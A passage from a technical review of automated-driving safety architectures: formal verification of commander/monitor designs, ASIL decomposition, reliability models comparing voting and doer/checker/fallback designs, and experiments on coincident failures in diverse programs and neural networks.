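The proof depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that every fault is permanent and that some monitor always detects it, so the model excludes brief disturbances such as a memory bit that flips once. It also assumes that power and the second network never fail, that the safety mechanism changes modes instantly, and that a vehicle is safe as soon as it begins a safe stop or an emergency stop. Finally, the model allows only combinations of faults that leave at least one degraded mode available, so the proof shows that the system will use an available mode, but not that one will always be available.

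### Proving that false alarms disappear

*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) examines a commander/monitor design, also called doer/checker. The commander plans a trajectory, the monitor calculates the free space on the road, and a checker forwards the trajectory only if it lies entirely inside that space. The monitor is deliberately simpler and less precise, which causes false alarms. If it slightly overestimates the size of a parked car, a safe path past the car can touch the edge of the free space and fail the check.

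Their remedy is the merged free space mentioned earlier. The monitor sends its free space to the commander, which plans only inside the area that both classify as free, so the commander's trajectory should pass the later check.

The proof compares the real system with an ideal one that never fails. It uses k-induction, which shows first that a property holds for the first k steps, and then that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. The property therefore holds for runs of any length. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and a laptop can check the proof in seconds.

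Mehmed and colleagues first proved the result for a model without shared free space, but they had to assume that a fault-free monitor accepts every trajectory from a fault-free commander, which rules out false alarms. Sharing the free space let them drop this assumption. In the new model, the system forwards the ideal trajectory when both the commander and the monitor are fault-free. If only the monitor is faulty, the system may output nothing, which activates a backup system, or forward a different trajectory that still passes the check.

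Model checking also revealed a case that the researchers describe as not so obvious. A faulty commander can produce a trajectory that differs from the ideal one but still lies inside the monitor's free space, and the checker will forward it.

The proof assumes that at most one of the three parts fails at a time and that they fail independently. The paper argues only informally that a failed checker goes silent, and missed dangers are out of scope. The equations define a working commander as one whose trajectory the monitor accepts, so the proof doesn't show that a planner can always find such a trajectory. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide approaches a gap that the commander measures at 2.5 metres. If the monitor adds a margin of 0.4 metres on each side, only 1.7 metres remain. No path fits, so the car has to wait or stop even though nothing is broken.

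### Why neither proof covers perception

Fu and colleagues model a fault as an event that a monitor detects. They list comparison with the safety channel as one technique for finding missed objects, but their proof treats detection as certain. If both channels miss a pedestrian, the model has no event to represent the miss. The requirement that a non-faulty component control the car would still be met even if the car hit the pedestrian, because both channels are working as built.

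Mehmed and colleagues represent perception as a function that turns sensor data into free space, without specifying the function. Their ideal system is the commander's own perception and planning without faults, and they assume that its trajectory is always safe. But if the commander's neural network fails to recognise a person in a dark coat, so does the ideal system, and the proof guarantees that the real car behaves the same way.

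Engineers can prove that the selector correctly handles the information it receives, but not that a channel detects every pedestrian. The second proof would need a mathematical description of all the camera images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody has, and a better model checker wouldn't provide one.

Neither study modelled a choice among equal channels, since both designs have a main channel. The same methods would suit the Safety Shell's rules if the model treats the risk times as arbitrary inputs. A model checker could test whether the rules always give exactly one result, and would probably find the inconsistency at exactly 1.9 seconds mentioned earlier.

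### May the channels meet a lower standard?

A manufacturer would save a great deal of work if having a selector allowed it to develop each channel to a lower assurance level. Engineers call this reduction assurance credit.

ISO 26262 allows decomposition, in which two sufficiently independent elements share an ASIL D requirement so that at least one can meet a lower level. The permitted pairs are QM with D, A with C, and B with B. *Fault-tolerant computer system for assisted and autonomous driving* (Poledna, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) applies all three to a primary channel and a second part that estimates the safe space on the road. If the primary channel is QM, the safe-space estimate must be ASIL D. The part that makes the final decision is always ASIL D.

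The B and B pair looks attractive for equal channels because, on the patents' assumptions, complex software can reach ASIL B. But the decision then depends on ASIL B inputs, and an ASIL D selector will reliably apply its rules even to wrong world models. Independence is also doubtful because, in the 2021 patent, one sensor part rated no higher than ASIL B supplies all the other parts. If the primary and the safe-space estimate share a camera, dirt on the lens can hide a pedestrian from both.

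The reasons for these lower levels also apply poorly to a selector among equal channels. BMW's fallback gets a lower level because it drives only while the car slows down, but any equal channel may drive for hours. In the 2021 patent, the primary gets a lower level because a separate part checks it. Equal channels check one another, so lowering the level for all of them weakens both the driving and the checking.

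ISO 26262 defines ASILs, but ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, doesn't use them. Decomposition may justify less stringent requirements for protection against broken processors, but it doesn't show that channel B will detect the pedestrians that channel A misses.

Aviation has a similar scale of development assurance levels from A to E, with A the strictest. Fenn and colleagues consider runtime assurance, in which monitors check an AI function and switch to a trusted alternative when necessary. If the monitors, the switch and the alternative all meet level A, current practice allows the AI function to meet only level C. The designer may take this credit only once, so it isn't available for the AI function if the aircraft's design has already used it at a higher level of the design. The monitors must also detect every failure condition of the AI function in all operating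 conditions, and no failure of the AI function may disable them. Fenn and colleagues think separation could protect the monitors from being disabled, but they doubt that designers can meet the detection requirements.

They find that a pattern called input partitioning and selection does not reduce the requirement on any part of the system. Several channels perform the same function, each for a different part of the range of inputs, and a selector routes each input to the right one. Their example is a collision avoidance system for drones, in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table takes over where the networks are known to perform poorly. Only one channel is responsible for any given input, so if it fails, the function is lost for that input. The whole arrangement is therefore equivalent to a single channel when viewed from outside, and every part inherits the full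 requirement. The lookup table could in principle do the whole job, and the main benefit of the networks is that they need less memory and power.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the selectors discussed here, because equal channels all process the whole scene and one channel can reject or replace another's plan. That makes the design closer to runtime assurance, where credit is at least conceivable.

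But a design can become input partitioning unintentionally. If one channel is good on motorways and another in towns, each may be the only reliable one on its own roads. The same can happen with types of object. In the earlier pairing of LAV and Transfuser, only LAV detected pedestrians, so the pair was a single channel for that hazard, and by Fenn and colleagues' reasoning LAV would have to meet the full requirement. Whether credit is justified must therefore be decided separately for each hazard.

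Regulators and standards bodies have been slow to settle such questions for AI. When Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023, Europe's aviation safety agency had published a concept for "learning assurance" that did not yet support the most critical functions, and a joint standard for AI in aircraft was still in draft. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. The TTTech patents and the aviation analysis are older, so none applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a selector. A manufacturer that wants to hold its channels to a lower standard still has to justify that itself, and it most needs evidence of how often the channels miss the same things.

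## Expert ratings and failure-rate models of whole architectures

A manufacturer usually has to choose an architecture before it has a vehicle to test, and ISO 26262 gives little guidance on how to choose, as *Methodology to Model, Evaluate and Decompose Safety Architectures* (2024) points out. To compare designs on paper, experts can rate them against a list of criteria, or analysts can give each part a failure rate and calculate how often the whole system would fail.

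### The working group's ratings

The expert ratings come from The Autonomous, an industry network that TTTech Auto started in 2019. Its Safety & Architecture working group first met in June 2021 and published a summary of its findings two years later, according to TTTech Auto (2023). The full report, *Safe Automated Driving: Requirements and Architectures*, followed on 1 December 2023. Drago and colleagues were still using its first version in 2026.

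According to Fraunhofer's preview, the members collected architectures from research literature and commercial publications and described them at a comparable level of detail. They then judged each architecture on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended functionality (the subject of ISO 21448). The judgements are qualitative, so they depend on the members' engineering experience rather than on tests.

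The group sorted the designs into three classes. A monolithic design has a single channel. A symmetric design has several channels that do the same job, as in voting, while an asymmetric design gives its parts different jobs, such as driving and checking. A design that selects among equal controllers is symmetric in this scheme.

The designs the group found most suitable all combine a doer, a checker and a fallback. According to Fraunhofer's preview, the group favoured this pattern because it addresses availability and makes ASIL decomposition easier. The preview does not separately rate selectors that choose among equal controllers. These have no permanent doer or dedicated checker, so they are presumably not among the favoured designs.

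Both reasons apply especially to asymmetric designs. The preview requires at least that the vehicle keep some degraded function for a limited time after a fault, and a fallback that only stops the car meets that requirement. A selector's main attraction is that the journey continues, which this minimum doesn't require. Decomposition also works best with unequal parts, because a strictly developed checker can justify a lower level for the doer. Criteria that gave more weight to completed journeys might have produced a different result.

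The ratings also come from people with an interest in the answer. The founding members of The Autonomous include TTTech Auto, TTTech Group, Infineon and NXP, according to All About Industries' *The game changer is removing the human from the equation*. In TTTech Auto's *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*, Wilfried Steiner argues for designs with a monitor and calls trade-off studies "largely missing". But NXP engineers developed Daruma, so the founders did not all back the same kind of design.

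### Reliability against self-diagnosis

An older calculation shows a drawback of voting. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared combinations of up to three sensors and four computers. They used a Markov model, which lists every state the system can be in, such as "two computers and three sensors working", and the rates at which it moves between them. They assumed that each computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and each sensor at 10⁻⁵, and that nothing is repaired.

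For the computers alone, those rates give the following chances that the system is still running.

| The system runs as long as | After 5,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| its only computer works | 61% | 37% |
| at least one of three works | 94% | 75% |
| at least two of three work | 66% | 31% |
| at least two of four work | 83% | 47% |

After about 6,900 hours, the two-out-of-three system is less likely to be running than a single computer, because it has three computers that can fail and shuts down when only one still works. Adding a fourth computer delays this point to about 14,600 hours. Julitz and colleagues recommend further research on two-out-of-four designs but leave open whether the added reliability justifies the extra cost.

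Julitz and colleagues reject the purely parallel systems in the second row, although that row looks far better, because these systems have no self-diagnosis. If three computers disagree and only one may still work, something must identify the working one. Majority voting does this automatically, but a system that needs a majority stops earlier. Julitz and colleagues add that better diagnostics would be an advance because parallel systems could then combine high reliability with less complexity.

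A selector among equals is meant to keep the car going as long as any one channel has a safe plan. How close it comes to the second row depends on how often it identifies that channel. The Markov model doesn't estimate how often this happens, because it covers permanent hardware failures.

### Four designs for a highway pilot

Drago and colleagues, from the University of Florence and TTTech Auto, modelled four of the working group's reference designs for a Level 4 system that drives on motorways.

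- **Triple modular redundancy** is the voting design from the beginning of the report, with three diverse channels and two identical voters.
- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback** is Kopetz's architecture. One monitor checks both the primary and the fallback.
- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback** comes from the patent by Koopman and colleagues. The primary and the fallback each have their own checker.
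- **AD-EYE** has a supervisor that sets limits within which the main channel may drive. If the main channel breaks them, a fallback takes over, and nothing checks the fallback's plan.

The method, called a stochastic activity network, represents the system as a set of places that hold tokens. A token in the place "Channel 1" means that channel 1 works. After a random time, a failure removes the token, and a second random draw determines whether the channel has gone silent or become erratic, meaning it keeps sending wrong commands. After each event, the remaining tokens determine whether the vehicle is working, safely stopped or in an unsafe state. Software then calculates the probability of each outcome over time.

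All four designs share the same inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a complex part (channel, monitor, fallback) | 10⁻⁵ per hour | none listed |
| Failure rate of a simple part (voter, selector) | 10⁻⁶ per hour | none |
| Share of complex-part failures that affect one part alone | 87.5% | 80%, 95% |
| Share of failed complex parts that become erratic | 30% | 10%, 50% |
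| Chance that the stored emergency manoeuvre succeeds | 85% | 75%, 95% |
| Rate at which healthy channels disagree (voting only) | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ |

The remaining 12.5 per cent of complex-part failures are common-cause failures, which disable two or more complex parts at once. Simple parts always fail alone and stop producing output when they fail. Drago and colleagues looked at the results after 5,000 to 35,000 operating hours and as operating time approaches infinity.

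| Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| No unsafe outcome so far | layer-wise, channel-wise, voting (low disagreement), AD-EYE, voting (medium), voting (high) |
| Still driving | voting (low and medium), layer-wise, AD-EYE, channel-wise, voting (high) |
| Share that finally end in a safe stop | AD-EYE, channel-wise, voting (high), then voting (medium and low) and layer-wise |

The layer-wise design ranks first on one measure of safety and near the bottom on another because it keeps driving after some failures. If its fallback layer fails, the primary keeps driving, and no backup remains if the primary fails later. The channel-wise design begins stopping the car at the first failure of any complex part, so its safety results are steady but its journeys are short. TTTech Auto promotes the channel-wise design, so the model's results at least do not simply favor the company's own choice.

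These long-run differences matter less in a car that gets repaired. In the model, a failed channel stays broken. A given channel has about a 30 per cent chance of failing within 35,000 hours, which is 96 years of driving for a private car used an hour a day and almost five years for a robotaxi used 20 hours a day. Drago and colleagues expect the comparative trends to hold in a more detailed model. But repairs would mostly help the voting and layer-wise designs, which keep driving on their remaining parts, so the order could well change.

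### The cost of harmless disagreement

The three versions of the voting design differ only in how often healthy channels disagree, yet they range from nearly the best to the worst because of the stored emergency manoeuvre. At the high disagreement rate, the voters lose their majority about once in 10,000 hours. If each loss triggers the manoeuvre and 15 per cent of manoeuvres go wrong, disagreement between healthy channels alone produces 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ unsafe outcomes per hour. That is almost four times the rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ that a single channel backed only by the stored manoeuvre would produce with the same inputs.

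Even that high rate is probably too low for diverse AI planners, since Hanselaar and colleagues expect perception systems to differ constantly in harmless ways. A voter that compares plans could lose its majority only once in 10,000 hours if it tolerated large differences, but then it would also match plans that shouldn't match. This is the study's best argument for choosing plans by estimated danger instead of similarity, although Drago and colleagues did not model such a selector.

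### Which inputs changed the results

Making more of the failures independent shortened the time until the system stopped, which looks odd at first. In the model, a part's own failures occur at the rate λp and common-cause failures at λ(1 − p), where λ is the failure rate of a complex part and p is the independent share. With three complex parts and one common-cause process, the first failure therefore arrives at the rate

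3λp + λ(1 − p) = λ(1 + 2p)

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the average wait from about 38,500 hours to 34,500, because turning one shared breakdown into several separate ones creates more breakdowns. The share of vehicles that end in a safe stop hardly changes.

Shared errors matter to a selector. In the voting model, two erratic channels cause an unsafe majority only if their wrong outputs coincide, which Drago and colleagues treat as rare. That is reasonable for two broken computers, since one may send the car left and the other right. But for functional insufficiencies, a shared error is almost the same event as a matching wrong plan. For example, two channels that both miss a pedestrian will usually both plan to drive straight on.

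As the share of erratic failures rose, the voting design stopped sooner, because voters handle silent channels more easily than channels that give wrong outputs. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design ran longer, but part of AD-EYE's gain came from undetected erratic fallbacks, so its longer running time was no improvement. More erratic failures also led to more unsafe endings in the voting and layer-wise designs.

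The success rate of the stored manoeuvre affected how the drive ended, but not how long any design kept driving. The effect was largest for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which use the manoeuvre most. For a selector, this suggests that the quality of the escape trajectory deserves as much testing as the rules for choosing a channel.

### How a selector among equals would differ

Triple modular redundancy comes closest to a selector among equals. All three channels do the whole driving task, none drives by default, and the car continues its journey after one has failed. But a voter that compares plans stops when all three differ, whereas the Safety Shell can still choose one of them. If only one channel remains, a selector could also test its plan, though only in that channel's own world model.

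In the channel-wise design, the monitor tests both trajectories against its own view of the surroundings. Drago and colleagues treat it as a complex part that can approve a dangerous plan or reject a safe one, and the voter as a simple part that can fail only by giving no output. A selector that calculates collision risks does checking more like the monitor's, so a fair model would give it the higher failure rate and both kinds of wrong decision.

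The largest difference is how long failures last. In the model, a failed channel never recovers, so failures accumulate, whereas a functional insufficiency may last only seconds. Suppose two channels each make one dangerous error per 10,000 hours, independently, and each error lasts five seconds. The errors would overlap roughly once in 40 billion hours. If the errors were permanent, each channel would have a 39 per cent chance of having failed after 5,000 hours. Independent coincidences are therefore negligible for brief errors, and the remaining risk comes from errors with a common cause and errors that the selector fails to detect.

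### A calculation for two channels

A short formula covers those two cases. Let λ be the rate at which the driving channel makes dangerous errors, meaning errors that would cause a collision if it kept control. Let s be the share of these errors that leave the other channel without a safe plan as well, and c the share of the rest that the selector catches in time. The rate of dangerous failures is

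D = λ × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

With illustrative values of λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, s = 5 per cent and c = 99 per cent, shared errors contribute 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and missed errors contribute 0.95 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, excluding faults in the selector itself. One channel alone would fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so adding the second channel and the selector reduces the rate about 17-fold.

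| Change to the starting values | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Channel errors at 10⁻⁵ per hour | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% of errors shared | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20% of errors shared | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Selector catches 90% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Selector catches 99.9% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

At the starting values, the shared errors account for 84 per cent of the total, and even a perfect selector could improve on a single channel by no more than a factor of 20. Making the selector ten times better at catching errors lowers the total by only 14 per cent.

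If the selector is worse than assumed, missed errors can outnumber shared ones. With 5 per cent of errors shared, this happens once the selector catches fewer than about 95 per cent. The hazards in Selva Kumar's tests were not equivalent to dangerous channel errors, but putting that monitor's 87 per cent into the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times the starting result. The assumption of 99 per cent is therefore generous on present evidence.

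The selector's own faults add directly to the total. If every selector fault were dangerous, a fault rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which Drago and colleagues use for simple parts, would raise the total to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At 10⁻⁵, the rate for complex parts, the selector would be the largest single source of danger in the car.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the selector brakes hard without need once in 1,000 hours. If one such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, false alarms add 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. If 15 per cent of stops went wrong, as in the Florence baseline, they would add 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the car would be safer with a single channel and no selector. Engineers can nearly always catch more errors by lowering the threshold for danger, but this also increases collisions from needless braking.

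Steiner's article *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* puts the target at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in roughly ten thousand years. Its starting estimate is about 600 times higher. Even with a perfect selector, meeting the target at the starting channel error rate would require that channels share only one in 10,000 dangerous errors. If the shared fraction stayed at its starting value instead, each channel could make only one dangerous error in about six million hours.

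The designs in the Florence study would miss this target too. In the channel-wise design, silent failures of the monitor alone trigger the stored manoeuvre about 6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If 15 per cent of those manoeuvres fail, the unsafe rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 90 times the target. Drago and colleagues meant their figures for comparing designs, not as predictions, and did not base them on road or laboratory data.

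### When the error rates are guesses

The exponential model in both studies assumes that the failure rate never changes. A chip maker can estimate a failure rate by testing thousands of identical chips and counting how many break. Errors in AI perception are harder to express as a rate per hour because they depend on the scene. A channel may drive for 1,000 hours on a dry motorway without a dangerous error but make three on one wet evening in town. A software update can also change the rate.

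The uncertainty in the result is much larger than the difference between most designs. If λ is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per hour, the shared fraction between 1 and 20 per cent, and the selector's success rate between 87 and 99.9 per cent, the two-channel formula gives values from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which differ by a factor of almost 3,000.

Comparing designs with the same inputs avoids part of this problem. Drago and colleagues chose equal failure rates because they had no data for assigning different ones, and they report that the order of the designs stays the same when all the rates rise or fall together. But the designs may differ in these rates, and a calculation with equal inputs cannot show whether that difference would reverse the order. If 5 per cent of errors are shared in both cases, a selector that catches 99 per cent of the rest leaves fewer errors uncaught than a cruder checker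 that catches 95 per cent (6.0 × 10⁻⁶ against 9.8 × 10⁻⁶). If the checker uses different sensors and shares only 2 per cent of the errors, while the selector's two similar channels share 10 per cent, the checker leaves fewer uncaught (6.9 × 10⁻⁶ against 1.1 × 10⁻⁵).

The inputs may also depend on one another. Fog that hides a pedestrian from one channel can also make the other channel's world model less accurate, so the selector is more likely to miss the first channel's error. The selector's success rate measured in clear weather would then be too high for foggy scenes.

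The Florence study also does not independently confirm the working group's ratings. Its parameter values are preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with that group, and Moritz Antlanger of TTTech Auto co-wrote both the study and the group's report. The model is better evidence about mechanisms, such as the harm done by needless emergency stops, than about which architecture is best.

Replacing the guesses with road data would take a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that shared dangerous errors occur less often than 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a manufacturer would need about 600,000 hours of driving without such an error. For the target of 10⁻⁸, it would need 300 million hours, with the software unchanged throughout. Engineers can estimate the shared fraction with much less driving by running several channels on the same recorded scenes, labelling what was there, and counting how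 often the channels are wrong together.

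## Experiments on whether diverse channels fail together

A selector can do better than a single channel only when at least one channel is right and another is wrong. To find out how often this happens and how often all the channels fail together, researchers give several programs the same inputs, compare each output with the correct answer, and count the errors that coincide.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) turns such counts into two measures. Coverage is the share of results that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. Suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third. No rule for combining the detections can exceed that coverage, because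 neither detector reported the dog.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that at least one channel has a safe plan. In the earlier case, one channel missed a pedestrian and the other missed a car in the next lane. Coverage of those two objects was 100 per cent, but both plans were dangerous.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on shared errors dates from 1986 and concerns N-version programming, in which separate programmers write the same program from one specification and a voter takes the majority result. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the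 task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight failed together. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together about 126 times. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

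Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. That fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs.

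Versions written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them and on 936 inputs in total. Version 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it was right on 287 of the 323 inputs where version 8 failed. So a selector that could always recognise a correct result would have failed on only 36 inputs when choosing between versions 8 and 22, compared with 323 when choosing between versions 8 and 20.

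The published counts also show how much such a perfect selector would have reduced failures on average. The table gives failures per million tests, averaged over all possible combinations of programs.

| System | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Majority vote among three | about 40 | about 1 |
| Perfect selector between two | 13 | 0.4 |

Shared failures made the perfect selector fail about 36 times as often as it would have if the programs failed independently, but it still failed only about one fiftieth as often as a single program. Choosing between two programs, it also failed less often than a majority vote among three, because two wrong programs are enough to prevent a correct majority. Real selectors would do worse, since they can't always recognise the correct result.

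Rejecting independence therefore does not show that diversity is useless, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it is. They concluded that calculations which assume independence can overstate reliability. They also limited this conclusion to the one application they tested, for which the programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They called the development process casual, the testing inadequate, and the task too small to leave much room for diversity. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

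In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voter compares outputs and two quite different mistakes can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. They also argued that the group's 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that its programs had less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's.

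That account comes from one side of the dispute, but a second experiment supports it. A group led by NASA collected 20 programs from four universities, using a method close to the critics' own, and ran them on about 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included one of their critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The NASA paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that redundancy's success in hardware doesn't settle the matter for software, because hardware parts that wear out can fail independently, while software fails because of its design. Neither side had compared development methods in a controlled experiment, so it remained unclear whether stricter development would reduce shared failures.

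*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in programs written by AI coding agents. It applies the 1986 statistics to 48 of these programs and finds 429 coincident failures, where independence predicts about 115. Mixing programming languages made the failures somewhat less concentrated, but using a different agent, model or language did not guarantee that a program would fail on different inputs. A manufacturer that used a different agent to write the code for each channel therefore could not assume that the channels' errors would differ.

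How serious such results look depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) expresses the reliability gain from majority voting as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. By the same approach, voting among three programs achieved about 94 per cent of the expected reduction in failures in the 1986 averages. But the remaining failures, which are the ones that could injure people in a car, were almost 40 times as frequent as they would be under independence.

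### Why separate work does not separate the errors

Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. Some situations are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a separately developed channel fails in situation x. Two such channels fail together in that situation with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all situations, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

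Here E is the average over situations and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the channels failed independently. The second term is zero only if every situation is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty adds joint failures.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of situations are hard, each channel fails in a tenth of them, and no channel ever fails elsewhere. Each channel then fails in one situation in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two channels would fail together in one situation in a million. Instead, both fail in a hundredth of the hard situations, which is one situation in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Three channels would all fail together in one situation in 100,000 rather than one in a billion.

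In this example, the channels fail independently of one another within the hard situations, but the low sun or fog that makes a situation hard affects them all, so they tend to fail together even though nobody copied a bug. When one channel fails, a second is still right nine times out of ten. A perfect selector between two channels therefore reduces failures tenfold, rather than the thousandfold it would achieve if the channels failed independently across all situations.

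The calculation assumes that the same situations are hard for both channels. If channel A failed only in low sun and channel B only in heavy spray, and those conditions never occurred together, the channels would never fail at the same time, which is better than if they failed independently. Designers therefore have a reason to look for channels with different weaknesses, for instance by using different sensors, rather than only having separate teams build them.

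### Neural networks trained apart

Three researchers at the University of Wuppertal tested whether neural networks can be made to fail separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation ρ between two networks' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If both have the same small error rate p, then

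P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If two channels each err once in 1,000 cases, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors makes them fail together about once in 10,000 cases, similar to the rate in the example with the hard situations.

Their interest came from the amount of testing required. They estimated that directly proving better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would cut this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low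 failure rates that life-critical systems need.

Gottschalk and colleagues first trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or sort small photographs of animals and machines. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the networks' initial values.

| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
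| Only the random start and course of training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and method of initialisation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Architecture made almost no difference. Separate data lowered the correlation, but this helped less than it appears to from the table, because the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate. The exact form of the formula gives a rate of about 6.5 per cent for both networks misreading the same letter, whether or not they shared data. For the photographs, the joint error rate rose from about 22 to 26 per cent with separate data. The loss of accuracy is odd, since Gottschalk and colleagues say every network trained on the same amount of data. A lower correlation helps a selector only if the channels also fail together less often.

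**Rewarding independence.** The researchers then added a penalty during training that, whenever one network gave a wrong answer, discouraged the other from giving that answer a high probability. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from over 91 per cent to roughly 72. A mild penalty worked best, leaving a correlation of about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 per cent. With five networks, at least one was right on 97 per cent of the letters after training with a moderate penalty, compared with 96 per cent after ordinary training. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been nearly 100 per cent.

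They also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, as a rough measure of difficulty. If difficulty explained all the shared errors, the correlation within each group should have been close to zero. In ordinary training, it was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident group. Errors in the most confident group must have been rare, and some may have been wrongly labelled images. Even so, when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too, so a selector would not have detected the error from their confidence or from disagreement between them.

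In the last experiment, five networks each received a flat image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The correlation fell to about 0.25, the lowest that ordinary training achieved. Each network was right only 70 to 82 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five was right on 97 per cent of the digits. The equivalent figure was 96 per cent for five letter networks that all received the same image, though each of those was about 91 per cent accurate. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that different inputs can make up for weaker channels.

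All five networks still failed together on about 3 per cent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Penalising shared errors brought no further improvement. Gottschalk and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The five views of a digit also differ less from one another than camera, lidar and radar data do.

### Three driving programs in the same traffic

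To motivate the Daruma pattern, Fu and colleagues ran three complete driving programs through the same simulated traffic. Baidu's Apollo is designed for city streets, the version of Autoware.Auto they used is for parking, and comma.ai's openpilot is for motorways. In this set-up, Apollo and Autoware.Auto detected objects by lidar, and openpilot used only a camera.

The researchers used ten runs with random crossing traffic at one junction and an eleventh in which a vehicle ahead turned left. The weather was clear and every traffic light was green. They compared each program's display with the simulator's record of what was really there and found 42 insufficiencies.

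| Insufficiency | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, orientation or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong type of object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable space | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** | **24** |

Apollo performed best overall, and Fu and colleagues judged that it could have driven most of the time. In the first of three errors they describe, a cyclist crossed quickly in front of the car. Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, while Autoware.Auto tracked it from the moment it reached the junction. In the second, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, which could have caused sudden braking, while Autoware.Auto estimated the size correctly.

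The third case is weaker evidence. Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming lorry would turn across the car's path, but the paper doesn't name a channel that predicted the lorry's path correctly. Of the three programs, only Apollo displayed predictions, so the zeros for the other two in that row don't mean that they predicted better.

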